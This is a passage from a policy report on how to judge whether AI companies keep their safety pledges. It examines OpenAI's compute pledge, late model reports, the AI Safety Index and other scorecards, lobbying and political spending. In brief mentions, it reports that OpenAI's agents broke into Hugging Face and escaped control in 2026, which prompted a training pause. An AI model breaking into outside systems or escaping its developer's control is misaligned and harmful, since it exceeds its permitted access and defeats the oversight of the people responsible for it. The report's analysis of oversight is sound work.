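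In the *Letter to OpenAI* from Senator Schatz's office, a group of senators asked the company to describe how it was meeting the 20 per cent promise or state the percentage it was actually allocating. OpenAI answered that it would continue to uphold the promise, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). The next day, Altman described the promise as a commitment of "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company", in a post that NDTV reproduced in *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers*.

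OpenAI has a partial defence, because it wrote in 2023 that it expected many teams to contribute, so it never promised all the compute to the one team. But it also described that team's work as additional to its existing work on the safety of products like ChatGPT. Altman's version of the pledge could include that product work, which makes it a different promise.

Nobody seems to have settled how to measure the 20 per cent either. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20 per cent in each of four years, 5 per cent a year, or a little at first and most at the end. Suppose OpenAI's computing capacity was 100 units a year in July 2023 and doubled annually. Over the four years it would have 1,500 units (100 + 200 + 400 + 800).

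- Altman's wording, if it covers all of the company's compute, requires 300 units.
- A fifth of the 2023 capacity in every year requires 80 units.
- A fifth of the 2023 capacity spread over four years requires 20 units.

On the last reading, OpenAI could do nothing for three years and then keep its promise by using 2.5 per cent of the final year's capacity. Few people who read the announcement in 2023 would have guessed that the promise allowed this.

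The four years end in July 2027, so on a literal reading the pledge has not yet been tested. "Rewritten before it fell due" seems the better description, because Altman changed what the compute was for and, apparently, what it was a fifth of. If OpenAI publishes no figures by next July, outsiders will also be unable to tell whether it kept the original promise. An assessor should not confuse the pledged fifth with a more recent figure. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about a fifth to its computing costs. That spending may well be worthwhile, but monitoring is not the research that OpenAI promised in 2023.

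The episode also shows a limit of scoring companies on their own publications. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI its mark for advancing safety research because it had developed the Preparedness Framework. According to Kahn's sources, managers were refusing the safety team's requests during months that Wang and colleagues' evidence covers, but their rules excluded press reports. They also gave credit for a good step even when the company's other conduct conflicted with it. Meta, for instance, got its mark for protecting children because it partners with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

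### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Under the 2023 commitments, companies also agreed to publish reports on major new models and to include the safety tests they had done. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without one. It published a six-page model card on 16 April and a fuller version on 28 April. In August, sixty British members of parliament accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises. Google said it was meeting its public commitments. It had earlier explained the delay by calling the March release experimental.

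The White House text sets no deadline for reports, so Google could argue that it kept the promise in full. That depends on what counts as a release. A report on a model's dangers is most useful when people start using the model, and the public could use this one within days, whatever Google called it. If the assessor had decided beforehand that a report is due on the day of public access, the outcome would be "partly kept", with a note that the report was three weeks late. Google had earned six of the seven marks for public reporting in Wang and colleagues' study, which used evidence that ended less than three months before the release. Even a company with a good recent record may report late on its next model when it is in a hurry.

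### When silence counts against a company

Wang and colleagues gave a zero when they found no adequate public evidence. A company with a zero may still have acted without publishing evidence, since only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Most of the zeros therefore belong under "cannot be known".

Public reporting is different, because a company that promised to publish and didn't has broken its promise. The sixteen companies earned 72 of the 112 marks for reporting. The other 40 are the study's closest thing to a list of broken promises, although a few depend on judgement. For example, OpenAI lost a mark for not reporting its model's limitations, even though it had described a number of safety challenges. Some companies could also reply that their models were out of scope. The July 2023 signatories' promises covered only models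 more powerful than the best then available, and the September signatories' promises covered only models more powerful than their own best.

When a company has good reason to publicise that it kept a pledge, its silence is also evidence that it didn't. A bounty for reporting faults only works if people know about it, so the eight companies that scored zero for this commitment probably had no bounty that covered their AI systems. Companies can reasonably say less about model weights for security reasons, but Anthropic mentioned its insider risk programme without revealing how it works, and other companies could do the same.

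### Kept, but would the company have done it anyway?

A company may keep a pledge because it was already doing what it promised. Salesforce received its mark for protecting children because it belonged to a task force, and the source that Wang and colleagues cite for this dates from 2019, four years before Salesforce signed. The first seven signatories scored 69 per cent on average, and the next eight scored 45 per cent. The first group had slightly longer to prepare, but Wang and colleagues suspect that its existing practices were closer to the commitments. If so, *a* in the earlier formula, the chance that a company would have done what it promised without a pledge, was high from the start.

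Dates can help show whether a pledge changed what companies did. If a practice began before the pledge, the pledge didn't cause it. If several companies act just before a deadline, the pledge probably had some effect, at least on timing. Google DeepMind and Meta published frameworks in February 2025, the month of the Paris summit, and xAI released its draft that month. This is modest evidence that voluntary pledges with deadlines work. Wang and colleagues suggest that, six months after signing, companies report what they have done, partly to show whether they changed anything.

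Easy pledges also fill a record with successes that are weak evidence of reliability. All sixteen companies met the indicator for joining a forum, and belonging to one government consortium was enough to meet it. Suppose a reliable company keeps an easy pledge 95 per cent of the time and an unreliable one 90 per cent, while for a hard pledge the figures are 80 and 20 per cent. An assessor who starts out 50 per cent confident that a company is reliable should be only 63 per cent confident after seeing it keep ten easy pledges. Seeing it keep one hard pledge instead would justify 80 per cent confidence.

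Now suppose the company keeps the ten easy pledges but breaks a hard one. It can truthfully claim to have kept 91 per cent of its pledges, but the assessor's confidence should fall to 30 per cent. This calculation assumes that the pledges are independent, which favours the company because ten reports from the same department are hardly ten separate tests of whether it keeps its word.

### Turning the record into a probability

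The earlier rule for updating a starting probability gives that probability the same weight as four past pledges, then adds the company's comparable pledges. A kept pledge counts as 1, a partly kept one as 0.5 and a broken one as 0. A pledge that the company weakened before it fell due should also count as 0 when the question is whether outsiders can rely on the next one. Pledges that have not yet been tested are left out of the calculation.

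For example, an assessor might start with a probability of 0.28 for a company that has made eight comparable pledges. The company kept two, partly kept one, broke one and rewrote one. Two are not yet due, and the outcome of the last is unknown. Without those three, the estimate is (0.28 × 4 + 2.5) ÷ 9, or 0.40. Leaving out the rewritten pledge as well would raise it to 0.45, so excluding rewritten pledges benefits a company that rewrites them.

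The estimate rises from 0.40 to 0.46 if the company kept the pledge whose outcome is unknown, and falls to 0.36 if it broke that pledge. The assessor should publish all three figures, and the company can narrow the range by disclosing what it did.

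## Using scorecards of company conduct

Few people judging a pledge have time to compile the company's whole record. Several organisations publish scorecards that can save much of this work by grading companies against a list of indicators. Before relying on one, an assessor should find out who made it, what it measures, what evidence it uses and how its makers combined the marks into a total. The assessor should also check whether the scorecard is relevant to the statement in question. A company can earn a respectable grade for passing safety benchmarks and publishing technical documents without ever letting an outsider check its work.

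### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades a wide range of conduct at nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the French developer Mistral, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, particularly AI. It published the Summer 2026 edition, the index's fourth, in July.

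The institute's staff collected evidence until 3 June 2026 from company documents, press reports, outside benchmarks and a survey they sent to the nine companies in April. Five companies answered the survey. The staff sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains and gave it to seven outside experts. Each expert graded the domains closest to their field, from A+ to F, against a written description of what each grade requires. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

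The table shows the grades of the five companies that later signed the White House accord. The sixth signatory, Nvidia, is not in the Index.

| Domain | Indicators | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | 9 | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety (plans for controlling far more capable AI) | 4 | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
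| Governance and accountability | 4 | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | 10 | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |
| Overall | 37 | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) | D+ (1.32) | F (0.65) |

Z.ai (0.88) and Alibaba Cloud (0.87) each got a D-, while DeepSeek (0.47) and Mistral (0.33) failed.

The most important finding for oversight pledges is in the reviewers' comments, where they concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic still got the highest grade for its safety framework, a B-. The reviewers were grading the whole framework, and Anthropic's has more detailed thresholds and threat models than its rivals', as well as outside reviews. The B- is therefore a poor guide to how likely Anthropic is to pause.

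### How the grades add up

Each domain makes up a sixth of the overall score, however many indicators it has. The institute sets no weights within a domain, and reviewers emphasise whatever they think matters most. If they weighted the indicators equally, each of the four on safety frameworks would count for 1/24 of the total and each of the ten on information sharing for 1/60.

The published letters don't quite reproduce the published scores. The institute uses the American grade-point scale, on which a B is 3.0, a B- is 2.7, a C+ is 2.3 and so on. Anthropic's six letters therefore average

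(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) ÷ 6 = 2.55,

but its published score is 2.66. The institute evidently averages the exact domain scores and rounds them down to letters only for display. Anthropic's overall grade shows the same rounding, since 2.66 is much closer to a B- than to the C+ in the table.

Rounding can also make a small change look meaningful. OpenAI got a C+ in the previous edition and a C in this one, but it missed a C+ by 0.02. (One sentence in the report still lists its grade as C+.) If five reviewers graded each domain, OpenAI would have kept its C+ had one of them marked it 0.3 higher in two domains. The panel also gained a member between the two editions, and the institute added two indicators to the domain on current harms, so a drop this small shows very little about OpenAI's conduct.

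An assessor of oversight statements has a particular reason to recalculate the scores without the information-sharing domain, because that domain is partly a measure of statements. Its indicators include signing the Seoul commitments and the European Union's Code of Practice, and warning the public about extreme risks. These are useful to record, but counting them as conduct would be circular if the question is whether a company's statements can be believed.

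Without that domain, the letter grades average 2.40 for Anthropic, 1.98 for OpenAI and 1.80 for Google DeepMind, so the order stays the same. The exact overall scores give the same order. Anthropic's six domain scores add up to about 15.96 (6 × 2.66), and a B+ that has been rounded down lies between 3.3 and 3.7, so its other five domains average between 2.45 and 2.53. The same calculation gives 2.14 to 2.20 for OpenAI and 1.81 to 1.87 for Google DeepMind. These ranges don't overlap, so the order of the top three doesn't depend on the domain that rewards talk.

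### Matching the evidence to the pledge

By a generous count, only about ten of the Index's 37 indicators concern outside oversight. For example, reviewers criticised Anthropic's military work under current harms, but that criticism doesn't help an assessor judge whether the company will admit an auditor. An assessor will usually learn more from one or two of the oversight indicators than from the overall grade.

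| Type of pledge | Indicators to read | What the Index reports, as of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| To admit outside auditors or testers | Independent review of safety evaluations; external testing before release | Almost no company had a genuinely independent review |
| To publish a safety framework | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Mistral and Z.ai had signed the Seoul commitments but published no framework |
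| To protect employees who raise concerns | Three indicators on whistleblowing | Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy |
| To report serious incidents to governments | Serious incident reporting | OpenAI had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body |

The first row shows that companies can rank differently on a relevant indicator than they do overall. Reviewers put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic on risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with more varied outside testers, although both companies' grades round down to C+. One reviewer complained that Anthropic had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint". In July, a reader who wanted to know which company was more used to working with outside testers would have had reason to choose OpenAI, despite its lower overall grade. That choice would still have needed qualifying,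 because OpenAI pays for some of this testing and, by its own account, outsiders finished testing only after its staff had been using the model widely for some time.

The same evidence gives some reason to doubt AI Central's claim that every signatory of the White House accord already operates its four layers of control. Reviewers found no internal or external audit mechanism in Google DeepMind's framework and no audit or oversight body in xAI's. The institute also recommended that Meta set up auditing for its own framework. This suggests that *a*, the probability that a company would have done the promised thing anyway, is below 1 for at least three of the six signatories, though a company may have an audit team that its framework doesn't mention.

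The Index's cut-off date fell before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, before Amodei's September essay and before either company let in embedded evaluators, so its grades don't reflect these events. OpenAI's lead on risk assessment, for example, doesn't account for the break-in.

Readers also mistake the grades for product ratings. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), the scores don't certify how safely any particular model performs and are more useful for comparing how suppliers govern themselves.

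### Criticisms of the Index

The most serious weakness, which the Future of Life Institute itself calls a significant limitation, is that it can't verify what companies report about themselves and has to assume that official reports are true. In its entry on the Seoul commitments, for instance, it records that Anthropic has "substantially implemented" its framework, citing Anthropic's own survey response. The institute did use investigative journalism to find practices that companies hadn't disclosed, and it left out subjects such as model weight security, where companies reveal too little for a fair comparison. Even so, an assessor shouldn't treat a company's description of its own compliance as independent evidence just because it appears in an outside report.

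The institute also keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a domain score of 2.0 came from four reviewers who all gave a C or from two who gave an A and two who gave an F. The average is less dependable when experts disagree. Suppose five reviewers graded each domain, their errors were independent, and their grades typically differed from the average by 0.7, though nobody outside the institute can check whether that figure is realistic. The standard error would then be about 0.13 for a company's overall score and about 0.18 for the difference between two companies. Anthropic's lead of 0.38 over OpenAI would be about twice the standard error of the difference, and OpenAI's lead of 0.27 over Google DeepMind about one and a half times.

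Confidentiality is partly justified, since a reviewer who gives a company an F may later need its permission to access its models or its funding for a student. The institute also publishes the evidence the reviewers saw, so critics can assign their own grades and compare results.

Companies earn credit on two of the ten information-sharing indicators for engaging with the institute's own projects. One indicator is whether a company answered the survey. The other is whether it endorsed the institute's October 2025 Superintelligence Statement, which calls for a ban on developing AI far more capable than people until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. A company might reject such a ban while sincerely supporting inspections.

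These two indicators can't explain the order of the top three companies, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all answered the survey and none of their leaders signed the statement. With equal weights, the two indicators together would make up only a thirtieth of the overall score. They may have affected the order lower down, where Z.ai beat Alibaba Cloud by 0.01. Z.ai answered the survey and its chief executive signed the statement, whereas Alibaba Cloud did neither. Z.ai still has no published safety framework, however, which shows that an endorsement can be weak evidence of conduct.

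The survey indicator is easier to defend than the one on the statement. OpenAI's admission that it has no written policy on notifying outside bodies probably didn't help its grade. If companies lost marks for candid answers but not for silence, they would have an incentive to stay silent. But penalizing silence may make a company that stops answering seem to be behaving worse when it is only disclosing less. According to Fortune (2025), xAI came fourth in the previous edition, ahead of Z.ai and Meta. It fell to seventh in 2026, when it didn't return the survey. The missing answers may explain part of its fall, although reviewers also cited reports that its chatbot had produced sexual images of minors.

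Mistral objects that the Index penalises open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. It told Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, that its customers can add the safety controls they need, and that open models are a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone. The objection has some force in the domain on current harms, where one indicator covers protections against customers retraining a model to remove its safeguards. A company can do little to prevent that once it has released the weights. But without that domain, Mistral's remaining grades are four Fs and a D-, level with DeepSeek in last place. A company that releases open weights can also publish the framework it promised in Seoul.

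Axios adds that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that one of them, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, wants companies to show that they can reduce the annual risk of losing control to one in a hundred million. A panel with standards like that will give every company low grades, which is a reason to be cautious about the letter grades and about headlines announcing that nobody got a B. The panel's strictness affects the ranking much less, because a strict reviewer is presumably strict with every company.

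However, views about regulation can affect the ranking. On the grading scale for information sharing, an A requires a company to advocate stronger safety standards in public and to legislators, while an F describes a company that actively undermines safety regulation. A company that opposed a bill because it thought the bill was badly drafted could lose marks even if its own safety practices were excellent.

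### SaferAI, Stanford and AI Lab Watch

SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in risk management, rates companies' published safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks on the 65 weighted criteria mentioned earlier, many of which come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. The researchers note that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But a company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on each criterion would score 51 per cent, so most could do much better without inventing anything new.

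Stelling and colleagues published the score, supporting quotations and reasoning for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, so readers can challenge individual marks, which they can't do with the AI Safety Index. The ratings cover only what a company has put in its framework. This avoids the problem of unverified claims, but it also means the ratings can't show whether the company follows its framework. They are most useful for judging wording. For example, seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

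SaferAI's scores are hard to compare over time. SaferAI last updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, so the percentages from December 2025 are out of date. Its first ratings were grades out of 5 instead of percentages, and *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* defined strong risk management as a grade above 4.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, measures how much companies disclose about their models. The latest edition, from December 2025, scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The team announced the results as *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, but it had also made several indicators more demanding, so a company's score could fall even if it disclosed as much as before. Before citing a lower score as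 evidence of a retreat, an assessor should check whether the company stopped publishing something.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) discloses on its first page that one of its researchers, Kevin Klyman, joined Google in October 2025. It explains that the team had finalised every score before he joined and that a colleague had independently reviewed his work. Disclosures like this let readers judge possible conflicts of interest.

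AI Lab Watch is the work of one researcher, Zach Stein-Perlman, who assessed in technical detail what leading companies were doing to avert catastrophic risks. He last updated it on 15 September 2025, and a companion site on companies' safety claims on 1 September 2025. Both still help establish what a company was doing or claiming at the time, but they don't cover pledges made in 2026. Citing them as current would misrepresent companies that have since improved or slipped.

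### Why a company's rank can differ between scorecards

A company can do well on one scorecard and badly on another without either scorecard being wrong. Wang and colleagues scored companies on the 2023 White House commitments by counting the steps they had documented by the end of 2024. OpenAI came first, Anthropic came second, and Meta earned 67 per cent of the marks. The AI Safety Index's reviewers judged whether companies were doing enough in mid-2026, and included subjects such as military use that the commitments didn't cover. Anthropic leads the Index, and Meta got a D+.

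Weighting can reverse a ranking even when two scorecards use the same evidence. In the AI Safety Index, Meta beats Alibaba Cloud on risk assessment (D+ against F) but loses to it on current harms (D- against C-). Suppose a scorecard used only these two domains and gave current harms a weight of *w*. With the grades converted to points, Meta would score 0.7*w* + 1.3(1 − *w*), and Alibaba Cloud would score 1.7*w*. The two are equal when *w* is about 0.57, and Alibaba Cloud comes out ahead if *w* is any higher. There is no correct value of *w*, so the assessor has to decide which domain matters more for the pledge being judged. Risk assessment clearly matters more for a promise about outside testing.

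Companies can also improve their grades more easily in some areas than in others. The Future of Life Institute designed the Index to pressure companies through their reputations, and its website lists ways each company could raise its score "with relatively modest effort". Following this advice may well make a company safer or more open, but a higher score that took little effort, like an easy pledge kept, is weak evidence about whether the company would delay a profitable model.

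### When scorecards share their evidence

Two scorecards that agree count as two pieces of evidence only if their makers worked independently. For its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute borrowed SaferAI's indicators for the domain on safety frameworks and drew on evidence SaferAI supplied, although the institute's own reviewers did the grading. It also used AI Lab Watch's list of technical research for the domain on existential safety. So when SaferAI and the Index both rank Anthropic's framework first, the Index's ranking adds less evidence than an independent one would.

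How much a second scorecard adds depends on how independent it is of the first. Suppose an assessor initially thinks two companies are equally likely to have the better framework, and each scorecard ranks the better company first 80 per cent of the time. One scorecard in a company's favour raises the probability that it has the better framework to 80 per cent. A second favourable scorecard raises it to 94 per cent if it is fully independent, but leaves it at 80 per cent if it copied the first. The Index and SaferAI are partly independent, so agreement between them would give a probability somewhere between those two figures.

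The overlap weakens only part of the Index. Without the two domains that borrow from SaferAI and AI Lab Watch, the remaining letter grades average 2.83 for Anthropic, 2.25 for OpenAI and 2.18 for Google DeepMind. Anthropic's lead therefore has some support from other evidence, but the gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind becomes too small to mean much.

The assessor's own record of a company's pledges can overlap with a scorecard too. In the earlier example, the company's record, including one rewritten pledge, gave an estimate of 3.62 ÷ 9, or 0.40. If the assessor then reads in the Index that reviewers criticised the company for rewriting that pledge, and enters the criticism as a further failure, the estimate falls to 3.62 ÷ 10, or 0.36, only because the same event has been counted twice. It is safer to use the scorecard to find the underlying evidence. The assessor can follow the relevant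 indicator to the original document and add the fact to the record only if it isn't already there.

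## Comparing statements with lobbying, spending and delays

Companies write much of the evidence behind a scorecard, knowing that someone will grade it. An assessor can learn more from lobbying, political donations and delayed products, because through them the company gives something up or pursues a result it wants. As with any costly signal, the test is whether a company that didn't mean its statements would have done the same.

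### Reading lobbying reports

Companies that lobby the US government report their spending within 20 days of the end of each quarter. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million between July and September 2026, the most of any big technology company. *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (Infobae, 2026) gives $2.15 million for Nvidia, $2.11 million for Anthropic and $1.53 million for OpenAI, a record for each. These add up to $5.79 million, but *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (POGO, 2026) puts the total at about $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the gap to differences in accounting, so an assessor should give little weight to small differences between companies.

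None of these sums is large enough to be a costly signal. Anthropic's revenue that quarter was $16.96 billion and OpenAI's was $10 billion, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). At those rates, Anthropic took in the equivalent of its lobbying budget in about 16 minutes and OpenAI in about 20.

The topics listed in lobbying reports are more useful than the spending totals. OpenAI lobbied on oversight of AI safety, tests of its models' cyber abilities and antitrust protection for sharing information, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026). That protection matters because rivals who agree to slow down together may be breaking competition law. A company that endorses a joint slowdown and asks for this protection is doing something to make the slowdown possible, though it may also want the protection for other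 reasons.

Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that a lobbying report doesn't show which side the company took. To find out, the assessor needs letters to legislators, bill analyses that list supporters and opponents, and any draft the company has circulated. The assessor should also check trade associations, because a company can praise oversight while its association fights the bill. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill in May 2026, but he signed it. Any member that disagreed with the association's request could have said so.

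### Positions on actual bills

The table shows what four companies did when legislators or regulators gave them a specific text. Federal pre-emption means that a national law overrides state laws.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California's vetoed bill of 2024 | Asked for changes, then wrote that the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed |
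| SB 53, California's law of 2025 | Endorsed | Didn't endorse; asked in 2026 for a stronger version | Didn't endorse | Didn't endorse |
| Federal pre-emption | Against it without a strong federal law; circulated a draft in 2026 that would override some state laws | Sought relief from state laws in 2025 | Supported it in 2025 | Funded political groups in 2025 to fight restrictive state laws |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Refused |

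All four companies say they want some form of oversight. Rubio-Licht reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American-led standards body in July 2026, modelled on the one that supervises stockbrokers. Elon Musk, who had supported SB 1047, called in September for companies to test one another's models before release. His company still got an F on the AI Safety Index, so a leader's support for a bill isn't enough to predict how the company behaves.

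One reason OpenAI gave for opposing SB 1047 was that the federal government should make the rules. It then took two years to back a federal audit requirement. On 15 September 2026 Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require outside audits of the largest developers (CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). He did so two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, when some regulation already looked likely. His endorsement is still better evidence than a general call for federal rules, because legislators can hold the company to a named bill.

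Anthropic's position is harder to summarise. In June 2026 it asked Congress not to block state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal one, as Sunil (2026), in *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*, reported. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes its main provisions:

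- The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
- Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to persuade a federal court.
- Developers could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.
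- The law would override state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

Anthropic's draft bill would also let evaluators certify themselves and would never allow the Commerce Department to set standards for them, according to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. He considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, but prefers the draft's provisions on company security and on AI that automates AI research. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI agrees that the draft is weaker, but called it "pretty reasonable" and more than other developers had offered, according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

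In Anthropic's reply, Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, wrote that the draft put the company's June proposals into legal language for a few congressional offices and left out some things it would eventually like to see in law. He also said that the pre-emption wording was not precise enough and that Anthropic would revise it. Mowshowitz (2026) answers in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company circulating a bill is showing what it would settle for, which is probably right. Anthropic also hadn't written the draft for the public, so it is less likely than an essay to contain promises meant to win public approval.

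The draft doesn't strictly contradict the June statement, because Anthropic could argue that the draft is the rigorous law it had in mind. The disagreement is about how rigorous the draft is. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that by 30 November Amodei was asking for a federal minimum that states could exceed, and for companies to remain liable for harm even if they followed the rules. That improves on the draft, but Congress had already moved in the same direction. Democrats had won both chambers, and on 19 November Representative Lori Trahan had outlined a new FRONTIER Act that would let stricter state laws survive.

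Her rewrite gives assessors an unusually good test. The original bill combined audits, which restrict developers, with pre-emption, which protects them from the states. A company that wanted the audits should also support the new version, while one that mainly wanted pre-emption will find reasons to become less supportive. The rewrite would also add audits of AI systems that help build their successors, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. A company now risks more by supporting the bill than it did in July, because the bill is stricter and may be more likely to pass.

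### Political money

Most of the industry's election money goes through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave $25 million to one called Leading the Future, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders gave it $50 million. Leading the Future opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". Anthropic has given at least $40 million to Public First Action, which opposes federal pre-emption.

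The two camps fought hardest over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act and ran for Congress. A committee linked to Leading the Future spent $8.3 million against him and an Anthropic-backed committee spent about $15 million for him, according to CNBC figures cited in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. He lost the June primary by 39 per cent to 35. By 20 October, Leading the Future's network had spent about $34 million on federal races, and groups that favour stronger safeguards had spent $39 million.

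Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". CNBC's figures don't support that for federal elections.

OpenAI says the Brockmans donated in a personal capacity, so an assessor should attribute the donation to Brockman and not treat it as OpenAI breaking its word. But Brockman signed the White House accord for the company and can presumably influence which rules it accepts, so the donation is still evidence of what OpenAI is likely to do. Reuters, citing the New York Times, also reports that the couple backed out of giving another $25 million. If OpenAI disagrees with Leading the Future, it could say which of the group's positions it rejects.

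Anthropic's $40 million is about five hours of its third-quarter revenue. An insincere company might pay that much to look good to people who worry about AI. The donation may harm Anthropic more politically than financially, since the money supports a cause that the Trump administration opposes. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has told a nonprofit in the Public First network not to spend the company's money on elections. This restriction is weaker than it seems, because a donation that pays for a group's other work can free money from other donors for campaigns. Anthropic also drafted a bill that included some pre-emption in the same year that it funded opposition to pre-emption.

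Election filings also have gaps. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and that a watchdog alleges this broke disclosure rules. An assessor who sees a payment to such a company may not be able to tell who ultimately received the money.

### Opposing a bill while supporting oversight

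A company can support inspections and still think a particular bill defines them badly or gives the job to the wrong agency. Three questions help tell a real objection from a pretext. Did the company say what wording it would accept? Did it change its position when legislators resolved its objection? Does the objection concern a flaw in the bill, or the part that would restrict the company?

Anthropic did fairly well on these questions over SB 1047. In July 2024 it sent the bill's author specific proposed changes, many of which he adopted, and in August it told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. But one of those changes limited the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred, which also made the bill less burdensome for Anthropic. OpenAI's preference for federal rules was a legitimate objection to a state bill, but it became more convincing once the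 company supported a federal bill.

Opposition to several oversight bills is much stronger evidence of a company's insincerity than opposition to one. Suppose a company that sincerely wants oversight opposes 40 per cent of bills because of their flaws, and an insincere one opposes 90 per cent. An assessor who starts out 50 per cent confident that a company is sincere should drop to about 31 per cent after it opposes one bill, and to about 4 per cent after it opposes four out of four. If it opposes two and supports two, confidence should rise to about 88 per cent. These figures treat each bill as independent evidence, so when several bills share the same flaw, confidence should move less in either direction.

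### What the costly acts cost

Companies have also given up sales, contracts and time. For each sacrifice, an assessor needs to know how large it was, who could confirm it, what prompted it and whether it relates to outside oversight.

| Act | What the company gave up | Who could confirm it | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic held back the first Claude, 2022–23 | A possible early lead in chatbots | Its staff and investors | Its own decision |
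| Anthropic refused Pentagon terms, February 2026 | A contract worth up to $200 million and other Pentagon work | The Pentagon | A customer's demand |
| OpenAI paused training, August and September 2026 | Weeks of work on its newest models | Mostly its own staff | Its agents' break-ins and escapes |
| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Sales of an improved model | Anyone can see that there was no release | Poor results in its own safety tests |
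| Anthropic paused some training environments, August 2026 | Several weeks of higher-risk training | Mostly its own staff | A summer of security incidents |
| Anthropic delayed its next model, November 2026 | At least six weeks | Its staff, and evaluators with enough access | Not a security incident, according to Amodei |

Anthropic had a working version of Claude in 2022 but released it only in March 2023, after OpenAI had launched ChatGPT. CSET interprets the delay as an installment cost because Anthropic gave up revenue over time to avoid encouraging a hasty race. Anthropic chose to wait, which makes the delay one of the more informative acts on the list. But it was then a small company with little revenue to lose, so the delay is poor evidence of what it would do now.

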